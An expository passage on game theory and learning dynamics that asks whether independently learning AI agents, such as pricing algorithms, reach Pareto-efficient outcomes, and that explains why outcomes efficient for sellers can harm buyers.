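# Do independently learning AI agents settle on Pareto-efficient outcomes?

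## Games, learning rules and the question of who benefits

AI agents learn independently when each one adjusts its own behaviour to raise its own payoff, without knowing the others' payoffs or how they learn. Examples include two pricing programs that rival shops bought from different vendors, and two bidding programs in the same advertising auction. Game theorists and computer scientists study where such agents end up after many rounds. The agents may settle on a Pareto-efficient outcome, meaning that none of them can do better without another doing worse, or they may get stuck at an outcome even though a different one would give all of them higher payoffs.

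An outcome can be efficient for the agents and bad for everyone else, though people often confuse the question of whether it is efficient with the question of who benefits. For example, when sellers all charge high prices, they benefit at their customers' expense.

Firms already hand such decisions to software. The OECD reported in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition in G7 Jurisdictions* (2025) that a growing number of firms in travel, entertainment, retail and platform services let algorithms set prices. Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, noted in *AI and collusion* (2026) that airlines, hotels and shops have done so for decades. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, give automated bidding for online advertisements and high-speed trading as further examples. More recently, firms have begun to use language models. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues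 (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, describe vendors' blueprints for a merchant's agent that connects to catalogue, stock and pricing systems and prepares price changes for a person to approve. Nobody trains these agents together. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, imagines a hardware store and its competitor across the street using AI pricing assistants, one running on a Google model and the other on an OpenAI model. Each assistant works for its owner, and nobody is in charge of the joint result.

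### Three small games

A normal-form game consists of the players, the actions available to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. The players choose at the same time. In the tables below, one player picks the row and the other the column, and the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
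| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. It gets 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. So both defect and get 1 each, although mutual cooperation would have given them 2 each. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. It is also a strict equilibrium, meaning that a player that switches alone gets less.

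An outcome is weakly Pareto optimal if no other joint strategy makes every player strictly better off. Mutual defection fails this test, and the other three cells pass. The two lopsided cells pass because the player who already gets 3 cannot get more. Total welfare, the sum of the payoffs of everyone who counts, is 4 for mutual cooperation, 3 for each lopsided cell and 2 for mutual defection. A weakly Pareto-optimal outcome can therefore be very unequal or wasteful.

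**Stag hunt**

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In the stag hunt, it takes two hunters to catch a stag but only one to catch a hare. If both hunt stag, each gets 4. If both hunt hare, each gets 3. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are strict equilibria, because a hunter who switches alone does worse. The hare outcome is inefficient but safe, since hunting hare does better on average if the chance that the partner hunts stag is below three in four. Lock-in occurs when agents keep playing an outcome like this one, even though they would all gain by switching together.

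The stag hunt also has an equilibrium in which the hunters randomise. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action, and its payoff is the average over everything that might then happen. If the row player chooses action i with probability x(i), the column player chooses action j with probability y(j), and T(i, j) is the row player's payoff in that cell, the row player can expect

Σᵢ Σⱼ x(i) · y(j) · T(i, j).

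If each hunter goes for the stag with probability 3/4, hunting stag yields 3/4 × 4 = 3 on average and hunting hare yields 3 for certain, so neither hunter has a reason to change. This is a mixed equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium in which at least one player randomises. It gives each hunter 3 on average, which is no better than the hare outcome.

**Matching pennies**

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
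| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The row player wins if the two coins match, and the column player wins if they differ. No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium, because the loser would always rather switch. In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability one half and gets 0 on average. One player's gain is always the other's loss, so total welfare is zero in every outcome. No change can help both players, so every outcome is weakly Pareto optimal.

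Mixed equilibria can therefore be efficient or inefficient, and so can strict ones. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) proves that mixed equilibria are efficient in a restricted sense if they satisfy a condition called local uniform stability. A broad family of independent learners can robustly reach the mixed equilibria that satisfy it. Strict equilibria have no such guarantee of efficiency, as the prisoner's dilemma shows.

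### How an independent learner moves

An equilibrium is a resting point, but its definition doesn't specify how players reach it. Bichler and colleagues note that, in the classical theory of repeated pricing games, firms that value future profit can sustain many outcomes, from roughly the one-period equilibrium up to nearly the monopoly price. The theory doesn't predict which of these a particular adaptive process will reach. Predicting that requires specifying a learning rule.

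So and Ma call a learning rule uncoupled when it does not depend on the other players' payoffs or learning rules. "Independent" means the same thing. An independent pricing agent may track a rival's prices and react to every change, but it has no information about the rival's profit function or how the rival learns. Without that information, it cannot deliberately help or hurt the rival, even if its owner wants it to.

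Most of the theory concerns agents that give a smoothed best response, a reply that favours better actions but keeps some randomness. The commonest version is the logit or softmax response. If u(a) is the average payoff of action a against what the others are currently doing, the learner plays a with probability

x(a) = exp(u(a)/β) / Σ_b exp(u(b)/β),

where the sum runs over all of its actions. The smoothing parameter β sets how random the reply is. Behind the formula is a compromise: these are the probabilities that maximise expected payoff minus β times Σ x log x, a term that penalises concentrating on a single action. As β shrinks towards zero the penalty disappears and the learner simply picks the best action. With a very large β it chooses almost evenly among all of them.

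In the prisoner's dilemma above, defecting always yields 1 more than cooperating. With β = 1, the logit response is to defect with probability e/(e + 1), about 73 percent. Lowering β to 0.25 multiplies the advantage by four in the exponent, which raises the probability to about 98 percent. Two players who both respond this way average 1.27 each at β = 1 but only 1.02 each at β = 0.25, so the pair does worse as each player pursues its own payoff more exactly.

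Learners rarely jump straight to their new reply. In the dynamics that So and Ma study, each round's strategy is a weighted average of the old strategy and the smoothed best response to the previous round:

new strategy = (1 − η) × old strategy + η × smoothed best response.

The learning rate η sets how far play moves towards the reply in each round. With β = 0.25 and η = 0.1, a player who starts by defecting half the time will defect about 55 percent of the time after one round and 81 percent after ten. The rule can also describe a large population in which only a fraction η of the members revise their behaviour at a time.

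A learner of this kind is short-sighted. It responds to what the others are doing now and does not try to influence what they will do later. Short-sightedness is separate from independence, and the difference matters a good deal for prices. Q-learning, an older and much-studied method, estimates an action's long-run return, and Nisan and Zerah attribute the high prices of Q-learning sellers to this foresight. Such a seller can learn from its own experience, without ever seeing its rival's payoffs, that a price cut today leads to a period of low profits.

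### Efficient for whom?

In the three small games, only the players have a stake in the outcome. In a market, buyers also have a stake, but they are not players and take prices as given.

Lee adapted a standard two-firm test market to four sellers. Each seller offers one product of quality 2 that costs 1 per unit to supply. Buyers weigh quality against price and may also buy nothing, and the share of them who choose seller i at price p(i) is

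q(i) = exp((2 − p(i))/0.25) / (Σⱼ exp((2 − p(j))/0.25) + 1).

This is the logit formula again, with buyers in place of learners and 0.25 in place of β. Economists call this number differentiation. The larger it is, the less a price difference affects which product buyers choose. A seller's profit is its margin times its share, (p(i) − 1) × q(i).

If each seller charges the price that is best for itself given the other three prices, all four charge 1.33, the Nash price. If they choose a common price that maximizes their joint profit, they charge 2.05, the joint-monopoly price. Any price above the Nash price is supracompetitive. The table gives Lee's figures for the two cases and the totals calculated from them. Consumer surplus is the value buyers get from their purchases beyond what they pay.

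| | Nash price | Joint-monopoly price |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.33 | 2.05 |
| Profit per seller | 0.0815 | 0.2011 |
| Profit of all four sellers | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Share of buyers who buy nothing | 1.7% | 23.7% |
| Consumer surplus | 1.02 | 0.36 |
| Total welfare | 1.35 | 1.16 |

For the sellers this is a prisoner's dilemma with prices in place of cooperation and defection. All four earn about two and a half times as much at 2.05 as at the Nash price of 1.33, so the Nash outcome is not weakly Pareto optimal among them. But each seller can gain by undercutting the others. Lee calculates that a seller who drops to 1.50 while the other three stay at 2.05 earns 0.34 instead of 0.20, and each of the three is left with 0.08, roughly what it would earn at the Nash price.

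Moving from the Nash price to the joint-monopoly price gives the four sellers 0.48 more between them but leaves the buyers 0.66 worse off. The difference of 0.18 is the value of lost sales, because 22 in every hundred buyers drop out even though they would have paid more than the product costs to supply. The Nash price is therefore better for society, by about 13 percent of total welfare, even though it is inefficient among the sellers. A learning process that reliably moved the sellers to the joint-monopoly price would do harm.

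When the Pareto test includes buyers, both the Nash price and the joint-monopoly price pass among outcomes in which all four sellers charge the same price. At the Nash price, any increase hurts buyers and any decrease hurts sellers. At the joint-monopoly price, buyers can't be made better off without reducing the sellers' profit. Choosing between the two requires comparing one group's gains with the other's losses. Total welfare is a crude way to do this, because it treats a unit of money as worth the same to a shareholder and a shopper.

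Even total welfare can be the same whether sellers compete or collude. Bichler and colleagues also study a market in which the products are identical and every buyer values them at the same amount. The cheapest seller makes all the sales, and everyone buys at any price up to that value, so the price only divides a fixed surplus between buyers and sellers. A cartel in such a market does not reduce total welfare, so any objection to it has to rest on the harm to buyers. In the two-firm version of the logit market, by contrast, the same researchers find that joint monopoly reduces total welfare by 13.7 percent, close to the four-firm figure.

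The interests of sellers and buyers sometimes coincide. If all four of Lee's sellers charged 3.00, the demand formula implies that each would earn a profit of 0.034, less than half the Nash profit, and buyers would get almost no surplus. Lower prices would then benefit everyone. Nisan and Zerah note that cooperation among agents may be what the public wants in settings other than pricing. For example, two programs that schedule lorries into the same loading bay are playing something like a stag hunt, and hardly anyone loses if they cooperate.

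So and Ma describe learners near a stable mixed equilibrium as behaving as if they were collectively rational, and they compare this to Adam Smith's invisible hand. The comparison holds when the players make up the whole society. But when the players are sellers, collective rationality is the purpose of a cartel, and Smith's argument depended on sellers failing to achieve it.

### Kinds of evidence

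A theorem covers all games and learners that meet its assumptions, but no others. A long-run result may also be of little use before the learners converge, and *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026) warns regulators against relying on eventual convergence to competitive prices. Experiments in small games make efficiency easy to check, but the games are far simpler than any business. Simulated markets add buyers and let researchers calculate who gains, but the researchers choose the demand. In a forced-deviation test, the researcher makes one trained agent cut its price and checks whether its rivals make the cut unprofitable, which is called enforcement. Rivals might react to a cut for other reasons, so *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) compares trained algorithms with untrained ones, and *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) subtracts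 the static response. Field data show real prices and margins, but usually not the algorithm behind them. Firms also choose when to adopt an algorithm, so its effects are hard to separate from those of the circumstances in which they adopted it.

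## Which mixed equilibria smoothed learners can reach

Independent learners sometimes fail to find a Nash equilibrium even when the game has only one. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that for every uncoupled learning rule, there is a game with a single equilibrium at which the rule doesn't reliably settle. They assume nothing about rationality, so the result holds whether players seek higher payoffs, ignore them or avoid them.

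An equilibrium is asymptotically stable if play that starts close enough to it stays close and converges to it. It is neutrally stable if play that starts nearby stays nearby without converging, for instance by circling it. It is unstable if play can move away from it no matter how close it starts. Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem shows that asymptotic stability cannot be guaranteed in every game. This includes the usual form of asymptotic stability, in which small departures from the equilibrium shrink exponentially.

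### Why the eigenvalues sum to zero

One of their examples is a three-player version of matching pennies from the economist James Jordan. Player 1 wants to show a different side from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only equilibrium, all three randomise evenly.

Suppose player 3's payoffs change slightly, so that player 1 must now show heads 51 percent of the time to keep player 3 indifferent. Players 2 and 3 still randomise evenly in the new equilibrium. A learning rule that always finds the equilibrium must stop adjusting there. But player 1 knows nothing about player 3's payoffs, so if it stays at 51 percent in the new game when the other two randomise evenly, it must also do so in the original game. This also applies to 52 or 49 percent. So when only player 1 has drifted from an even mix, the rule does not move player 1 back towards it, and the same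 is true of the other two players.

Near a resting point, small departures change according to a matrix that describes how each player's adjustment responds to each player's drift. In continuous time, a departure along one of the matrix's eigenvectors changes like exp(λt), where λ is the eigenvalue. It shrinks if λ has a negative real part, grows if the real part is positive and circles if λ is purely imaginary. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, which describe how each player responds to its own drift and are all zero here. The eigenvalues therefore cannot all have negative real parts, and if departures shrink in one direction, they grow in another.

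For learners that seek higher payoffs, the zeros arise because a player's expected payoff is linear in its own probabilities. The gain from switching a little probability from tails to heads therefore depends on what the others are doing, not on how often the player already shows heads. Game theorists collect these effects in the game Jacobian, J. Its block for players n and m records how player n's gain from changing its own strategy varies with player m's strategy, so the diagonal blocks are zero. *The Invisible Hand of Stability* (So, 2026) notes that many separate proofs that learners fail to converge to mixed equilibria rest on this fact. The argument doesn't apply to strict equilibria, because each player's best action stays best after a small departure from equilibrium.

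Hart and Mas-Colell list some families of games in which uncoupled rules do reach equilibrium, including two-player zero-sum games. In such a game, a player can work out the opponent's payoffs from its own, so an uncoupled rule isn't missing any information.

Their theorem also assumes that learners have no memory beyond the current strategies. In *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Toonsi and Shamma (2026) let learners keep extra internal variables, such as forecasts of payoffs. They prove that for any regular, isolated equilibrium in which every player uses every action, some uncoupled rule with such variables converges to it from nearby. They also show that no single rule does so in all games, by constructing pairs of games in which any rule that learns the mixed equilibrium of one must fail in the other. Some equilibria require learners whose internal variables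 are unstable, and such a learner may fail to find its best action even when its surroundings stop changing.

### Earlier results for smoothed learners

In fictitious play, a model from 1951, each player best-responds to the frequencies with which the others have chosen their actions so far. The best response is usually a single action, so behaviour can't converge to a mixed equilibrium even when the players' beliefs do. Drew Fudenberg and David Kreps dealt with this in 1993 by adding a random shock to each player's payoffs in every round, as *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play* (Hofbauer and Sandholm, 2002) recounts. A player who is almost indifferent between two actions then chooses either one with a probability that varies smoothly with its beliefs. Fudenberg and Kreps proved that such players converge with probability one in games with two players, two actions each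 and a unique equilibrium, even if it is mixed.

Benaïm and Hirsch (1999), in *Mixed Equilibria and Dynamical Systems Arising from Fictitious Play in Perturbed Games*, extended this to two-by-two games with several equilibria. They also showed that it fails in Jordan's three-player game, where the probability of convergence is zero over a broad range of parameters, provided the shocks are not too large.

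Ellison and Fudenberg (2000), in *Learning purified mixed equilibria*, found that once each player has three actions, the stability of a mixed equilibrium often depends on the distribution of the payoff shocks. Equilibria in which both players use all their actions are stable in zero-sum games, apart from exceptional cases, but usually unstable in symmetric games with symmetric shocks. Hofbauer and Sandholm then proved global convergence for four classes of games, including zero-sum games. They also showed that any model with smooth random shocks gives the same choice probabilities as a model in which the player maximises its payoff minus a penalty on its mixed strategy. An entropy penalty, for example, produces the logit response.

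*Learning in Perturbed Asymmetric Games* (Hofbauer and Hopkins, 2004) shows that in two-player games, an isolated equilibrium in which both players use every action is stable under all penalties if and only if the game is a rescaled zero-sum game. A game is rescaled zero-sum if you can make it zero-sum by multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive number and adding amounts that depend only on the other player's action. The added amounts don't change what either player wants to do. In these games the learners converge from every starting point, at least in continuous time, which approximates very small learning rates.

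### From the update rule to uniform stability

So and Ma extend the analysis to any number of players, each of whom moves a fraction η of the way towards its smoothed best response each round. In place of entropy, the penalty that β multiplies can be any smooth, strictly convex function that becomes infinitely steep as the probability of an action approaches zero. Let Φ be the function that maps all players' current strategies to their smoothed best responses.

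Play stops changing when every player's strategy is already the smoothed best response to the others. At this point, called a smoothed equilibrium, no player could gain more than β times the range of its penalty by switching strategies. With the entropy penalty and two actions, this limit is about 0.69β. As β falls to zero, smoothed equilibria approach Nash equilibria.

To find out whether a smoothed equilibrium attracts play, So and Ma linearise the rule around it. The derivative of Φ is H⁻¹J/β, where J is the game Jacobian and H is a matrix containing the curvature of each player's penalty. H has one block per player, each of them positive definite, so a player's reply always moves in a direction that raises its own payoff. If λ is an eigenvalue of H⁻¹J, the corresponding eigenvalue of the whole update is

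1 − η + ηλ/β.

Small departures shrink if every such number has absolute value below one.

The diagonal blocks of H⁻¹J are zero too, so the λ's still sum to zero. But each round also keeps only a share 1 − η of the previous departure, and this damping can make the learners converge instead of circling endlessly. This convergence doesn't contradict Hart and Mas-Colell, because the resting point is a smoothed equilibrium, which is usually slightly away from the Nash equilibrium.

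If some λ has a positive real part, the damping is not enough when β is small, because dividing by β magnifies the growth. The λ's sum to zero, so if one has a negative real part, another must have a positive one. The damping can therefore be enough at small β only if every λ is purely imaginary. If this holds for every block-diagonal, positive-definite H, So and Ma call the equilibrium pointwise uniformly stable. They call it locally uniformly stable if the condition also holds at all strategies in some region around the equilibrium.

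The condition must hold for every H because players don't know how the others learn. Any small change of strategy that raises a player's payoff equals the direction of steepest improvement multiplied by some positive-definite matrix. Checking every H therefore covers every direction in which a payoff-seeking player might move.

In two-player games, J is the same at all strategies, so the pointwise and local conditions are equivalent. For the equilibria that Hofbauer and Hopkins studied, both conditions hold exactly when the game is a rescaled zero-sum game. With three or more players, J can vary, and an equilibrium may satisfy the pointwise condition but not the local one.

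### Matching pennies and a coordination game

In matching pennies, let x be the probability that the row player shows heads and y the probability that the column player does. With payoffs of ±1, the row player's expected payoff is (2x − 1)(2y − 1), and the column player's is the negative of that. The row player's payoff changes with x at the rate 2(2y − 1), which increases by 4 for each unit of y. The column player's payoff changes with y at the rate −2(2x − 1), which decreases by 4 for each unit of x. The off-diagonal entries of J are therefore 4 and −4.

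The entropy penalty has a curvature of 4 at an even mix. Dividing by it leaves off-diagonal entries of 1 and −1, and the eigenvalues of that matrix are i and −i. The eigenvalues of the update are thus

1 − η ± iη/β.

Play converges if (1 − η)² + (η/β)² is below one, which simplifies to

η < 2β²/(β² + 1).

At β = 0.1, the limit on η is about 0.02. Suppose the row player drifts to 51 percent heads. The column player responds by showing tails more often, the row player then moves towards tails, and the two keep circling the equilibrium. If η is 0.01, each loop is a little smaller than the last. If η is 0.05, both players overreact to outdated strategies, and their distance from the equilibrium grows by about 7 percent a round.

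The table gives the limit for three values of β, along with the learning rate that converges fastest and the number of rounds it takes to halve a small departure.

| β | Learning rates that converge | Fastest learning rate | Rounds to halve a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | below 0.0198 | 0.0099 | 139 |
| 0.01 | below 0.0002 | 0.0001 | about 13,900 |

Making the replies ten times more exact makes learning about a hundred times slower.

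Now let both players win 1 if the coins match and lose 1 if they differ. The game still has an equilibrium in which both randomise evenly, but the off-diagonal entries of J are now both 4, and the eigenvalues of H⁻¹J are 1 and −1. One eigenvalue of the update is

1 − η + η/β,

which is above one for every η as soon as β is below 1. At β = 0.1 a small departure grows by 9 percent a round if η is 0.01, and by 0.9 percent if η is 0.001. Learning more slowly only delays the departure.

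The instability arises because each player amplifies the other's drift. At β = 0.5, if one player shows heads 60 percent of the time, the other replies with heads 69 percent of the time, which gives the first reason to play heads even more often. At β = 1, the reply to 60 percent is 59.9 percent, so the drift dies out, though the players then barely respond to their payoffs. A general theorem in Wang (2026), *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points*, implies that in both games, logit learners with β above 1 have a single resting point and reach it from any starting point.

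The mixed equilibrium of the stag hunt, in which each hunter goes for the stag three times in four, is unstable for the same reason. A rescaled partnership game is one that the same kind of rescaling turns into a game of identical payoffs. Hofbauer and Hopkins prove that in all such games, isolated mixed equilibria that use all actions are unstable under every penalty when β is small enough.

Conflict between players isn't enough to make a mixed equilibrium stable. In Jordan's three-player game with payoffs of ±1 and entropy smoothing, the eigenvalues of H⁻¹J are −1 and 0.5 ± 0.87i. The complex pair has real part 0.5, so the even mix is unstable at every learning rate when β is below 0.5.

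### The convergence and non-convergence results

So and Ma's main convergence theorem concerns a game with a unique Nash equilibrium that is fully mixed and locally uniformly stable. For any choice of penalties, and any β small enough that the smoothed equilibrium lies in the uniformly stable region, play that starts close enough to the smoothed equilibrium converges to it if

η ≤ ½ · β²/(β² + W²).

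The constant W depends on how fast play circles, and it equals 1 in matching pennies with entropy smoothing. In that case, the theorem applies to learning rates up to about 0.005 when β = 0.1, which is a quarter of the exact limit.

Under the theorem, the distance to the smoothed equilibrium shrinks roughly like exp(−ηt/2). Since η must be of order β², the number of rounds needed to get close to it grows like 1/β². The gap between the smoothed equilibrium and an exact Nash equilibrium, measured by how much a player could gain by switching, is of order β. Players who choose β to suit the number of rounds T can therefore reach an error of order T^(−1/2), apart from logarithmic terms, so reducing the error by a factor of ten takes about a hundred times as many rounds.

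The non-convergence result applies to a fully mixed equilibrium that is not even pointwise uniformly stable. For such an equilibrium, some H gives an eigenvalue λ with a positive real part c, and So and Ma construct penalties with the curvature given by this H. The real part of the update's eigenvalue is then about 1 − η + ηc/β, which exceeds one for every η when β is below c. As β shrinks, the smoothed equilibria under these penalties either don't approach the Nash equilibrium or become unstable.

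In many games, players never use some of their actions in equilibrium. So and Ma extend the convergence theorem to these partly mixed equilibria if every unused action is strictly worse than the ones in use. They delete the unused actions and check for local uniform stability in the smaller game. Smoothed learners still try the deleted actions occasionally, so the proof requires the probability of this to fall faster than β. The entropy penalty easily meets this condition. Suppose each player in matching pennies could also refuse to play, for a payoff of −2 whatever the other player does. At equilibrium with β = 0.1, a logit learner would refuse about once in a billion rounds. The extension doesn't cover equilibria in which an unused action is exactly as good as the ones in use.

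### How far the results reach

The convergence theorem is local, so it covers only starting points near the equilibrium. In its proof, this region shrinks at least in proportion to β as replies become more exact. This matters less for two players, because Hofbauer and Hopkins showed that convergence is global in the games concerned. There is no comparable result for uniformly stable equilibria in general with more players.

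If the game has a unique equilibrium, the smoothed equilibria approach it as β falls. The extension to partly mixed equilibria does not require uniqueness and instead assumes directly that the smoothed equilibria approach the equilibrium in question. The players in So and Ma's model also see one another's full mixed strategies in each round. A pricing agent usually sees only the prices its rivals charged. This is closer to smoothed fictitious play, in which players track how often each action has been played, and each new round changes those frequencies less.

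Outside the two-by-two case, most games with mixed equilibria don't satisfy uniform stability. In a two-by-two game with a fully mixed equilibrium, the condition holds whenever the players' interests conflict as in matching pennies, and small changes in the payoffs don't affect that. When two players have three actions each, the game must be a rescaled zero-sum game, and a small change to a single payoff is enough to break the condition. With three players who have two actions each, H⁻¹J has three eigenvalues. Non-zero imaginary eigenvalues come in pairs, so one of the three would have to be exactly zero for the condition to hold.

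A particular kind of learner may still converge when the test is failed, because the non-convergence result shows only that some penalties lead to instability. So and Ma believe the result can be extended to almost all penalties, but Hofbauer and Hopkins had already noted that, in many games with three or more actions, a mixed equilibrium can be stable under some penalties and unstable under others. A small hide-and-seek game shows how this happens. The seeker picks a row and gets 1 for choosing the hider's location.

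| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 | 0, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **B** | 0, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 4 |
| **C** | 0, 4 | 0, 4 | 1, 0 |

If both players choose each location a third of the time, neither can gain by switching. The ratio of the hider's stakes to the seeker's is twice as large for shifts between C and either A or B as for shifts between A and B, so this is not a rescaled zero-sum game. By Hofbauer and Hopkins's theorem, some smoothing penalties therefore make the equilibrium unstable.

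With the entropy penalty, however, the eigenvalues of H⁻¹J are ±0.47i and ±0.67i. All four are purely imaginary, so logit learners who start nearby converge, and at β = 0.1 they do so at any learning rate below about 0.044. Slightly different penalties also lead to convergence, because the squares of the eigenvalues are two distinct negative numbers, and a small change in the penalties keeps them real and negative. The stronger claim that almost all penalties prevent convergence is therefore false for this game. Ordinary logit learners can reach some mixed equilibria that are not uniformly stable, and So and Ma's efficiency theorem does not cover those.

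## Does a stable mixed equilibrium guarantee efficiency?

At a fully mixed equilibrium, each player gets the same expected payoff from every action, so we can tell little from the equilibrium alone about whether the players' interests agree. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) point out in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* that it remains an equilibrium if we reverse the sign of any player's payoffs. Choosing each side half the time is therefore an equilibrium both of matching pennies and of the game in which both players win by matching. Smoothed learners can settle there in matching pennies, but they leave it in the other game, where both would gain by agreeing on a side. More generally, So and Ma prove a link between stability and the absence of such a joint gain.

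### What the theorem states

Their Theorem 1 covers fully mixed equilibria in games with any number of players. Such an equilibrium is strategically Pareto optimal, at least among nearby strategies, if it is locally uniformly stable. This stability condition allows smoothed learners to converge to the equilibrium whatever their penalties.

A player's strategic payoff is its payoff minus what it would have got by keeping to its equilibrium strategy while the others played the same strategies. An equilibrium is strategically Pareto optimal if no joint strategy gives every player a positive strategic payoff.

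In the mixed equilibrium of the stag hunt, each hunter goes for the stag with probability 3/4. If one hunter raises this probability by u and the other by v, the first hunter's payoff is

3 + 3v + 4uv.

The term 3v depends only on the partner's change, so the strategic payoff is 4uv. If both always hunt stag, u and v are both 1/4 and each hunter's payoff rises from 3 to 4. The 3v term accounts for 0.75 of that increase, and the strategic payoff accounts for the other 0.25. Both hunters have a positive strategic payoff, so the equilibrium is not strategically Pareto optimal.

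The comparison must be with the equilibrium strategy, because even matching pennies would fail with another benchmark. Suppose the row player shows heads a quarter of the time and the column player shows heads three quarters of the time. The row player gets 0.25 more, and the column player 0.75 more, than each would get by always showing tails against the same opponent strategy. At equilibrium, neither player does better than they would by always showing tails.

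### Why stability rules out a joint gain

The proof examines one proposed joint move at a time. We can describe how far each player goes along with the move by a number from 0 to 1. At 0 the player keeps to its equilibrium strategy, and at 1 it makes its full part of the move. A player's strategic payoff is its own number multiplied by a marginal gain that depends only on the other players' numbers. When all the numbers are 0, every marginal gain is zero.

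With two players, the strategic payoffs are

f₁ = a · x₁ · x₂ and f₂ = b · x₁ · x₂,

where x₁ and x₂ are the dial settings, which may also be negative, and a and b are constants. The matrix that governs learning has zeros on its diagonal and a and b off it, so its eigenvalues are ±√(ab). They are purely imaginary or zero if and only if ab ≤ 0. Both players can gain together only if a and b have the same sign. If both are positive, the players turn their dials the same way, and if both are negative, they turn them in opposite ways. Stability and the absence of a joint gain therefore both come down to ab ≤ 0. In matching pennies a and b have opposite signs, and in the game that both players win by matching they have the same sign.

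With more players, So and Ma first show that the dials inherit uniform stability, meaning the eigenvalues stay purely imaginary however fast each player turns its dial. Slowing some players to a standstill shows that the same holds for every smaller group. The determinant of a group's matrix is the product of its eigenvalues. Each imaginary pair, iω and −iω, contributes ω², which is never negative, and a group with an odd number of players has a zero eigenvalue, which makes its determinant zero. Every group's determinant is therefore zero or positive, which is the definition of a P₀-matrix. Reversing all the signs in the matrix gives another P₀-matrix.

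So and Ma then use a 1973 result by Moré and Rheinboldt. If a function's matrix of derivatives is a P₀-matrix throughout a box, then moving between any two points in the box changes at least one input whose corresponding output doesn't move in the opposite direction. They apply this to the marginal gains with their signs reversed. When all dials turn from 0 to 1, at least one player's marginal gain must end up at zero or below, so that player gains nothing from the move. The same argument applies to every joint move within the region of uniform stability.

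A shorter proof by So covers games in which each player's payoff is a sum of payoffs from two-player games. In these games, uniform stability implies that some positively weighted sum of all players' strategic payoffs is always zero, so if some players gain, others must lose.

### How many games qualify

Hervé Moulin and J.-P. Vial introduced the two-player version of these games in 1978 as strategically zero-sum games. They are in effect the rescaled zero-sum games for which Hofbauer and Hopkins proved stability. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2022) describe them in *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* as exactly the two-player games whose fully mixed equilibria no correlation scheme can improve. In such a scheme, a mediator draws a pair of actions at random, and each player must do at least as well by leaving its choice to the mediator as by picking any fixed action.

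Uniformly stable mixed equilibria are common in two-by-two games. If all eight payoffs are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, a quarter of the games have a fully mixed equilibrium, and half of those equilibria are uniformly stable. With k actions per player, uniform stability requires (k − 1)² − 1 exact equalities between the payoffs, which means three equalities when k = 3 and 80 when k = 10.

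A larger game can still have an equilibrium in which each player mixes over just two actions, and the convergence result extends to many such equilibria. But the efficiency guarantee then covers only the actions the players use. Suppose the players of matching pennies can also cooperate. If both do, each gets 5. If only one does, it gets −2 and the other gets 0. Mixing evenly over heads and tails is still an equilibrium, since a player who cooperates alone gets −2 instead of an average of 0. Logit learners that start near this equilibrium, with small enough β and η, settle close to it and get about 0 each.

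### The converse

The abstract of So and Ma's first version also states a converse, that under mild conditions any mixed equilibrium that is weakly Pareto optimal, again counting only strategic payoffs, is uniformly stable. The July 2026 version proves only that stability implies efficiency, although its introduction still repeats the converse.

The converse does hold for two players when each one's payoff responds to the other's strategy in every direction that matters to the other. In outline, the proof is that if there is no joint gain, one player's strategic payoff can be positive only where the other's is negative, so the two payoffs must be negative multiples of each other.

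With three players the converse is false. Let each player show heads or tails. Player 1 wants to match both of the others. Player 2 wants to differ from player 1 and match player 3. Player 3 wants to differ from both of the others. Each comparison wins or loses the player 1, except that player 3's comparison with player 1 counts double. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the players' probabilities of heads minus their probabilities of tails, their expected payoffs are

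x₁(x₂ + x₃), x₂(x₃ − x₁) and −x₃(2x₁ + x₂).

In the only equilibrium, all three players randomise evenly and each get 0. No joint strategy gives all three more. Reversing all the signs leaves the payoffs unchanged, so we only need to check positive x₃. Player 3 then gains only if 2x₁ + x₂ is negative.

- If x₁ is positive, x₂ is below −2x₁. Player 2 then gains only if x₃ is below x₁, but this makes x₂ + x₃ negative and player 1 loses.
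- If x₁ is negative, player 1 gains only if x₂ is below −x₃. Player 2 then loses, because x₃ − x₁ is positive.
- If x₁ is zero, player 1 gets nothing.

The equilibrium is therefore efficient. But with entropy smoothing, the eigenvalues are about −0.25 and 0.12 ± 2.0i, so logit learners move away from the equilibrium at every learning rate when β is below about 0.12.

Learners can also settle at an inefficient mixed equilibrium if it is stable under their own learning rule but not uniformly stable. In the hide-and-seek game with locations A, B and C, logit learners settle at the even mix, where the seeker finds the hider a third of the time and the hider gets 2.67 on average. Both would do better if the hider always chose A and the seeker searched A 40 percent of the time and C otherwise. The seeker would then find the hider 40 percent of the time, and the hider would get 2.8 on average.

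Anagnostides and colleagues found a more extreme case with optimistic gradient descent, a rule that extrapolates from the last two rounds. They constructed two-player games with continuous strategies in which this rule always converges to an equilibrium with zero total welfare, even though another equilibrium can have arbitrarily high welfare.

### Payoffs that a player's own action cannot change

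Even uniform stability says nothing about the part of the payoffs that strategic Pareto optimality leaves out. Add 4 to each player's payoff in matching pennies whenever the opponent plays heads:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
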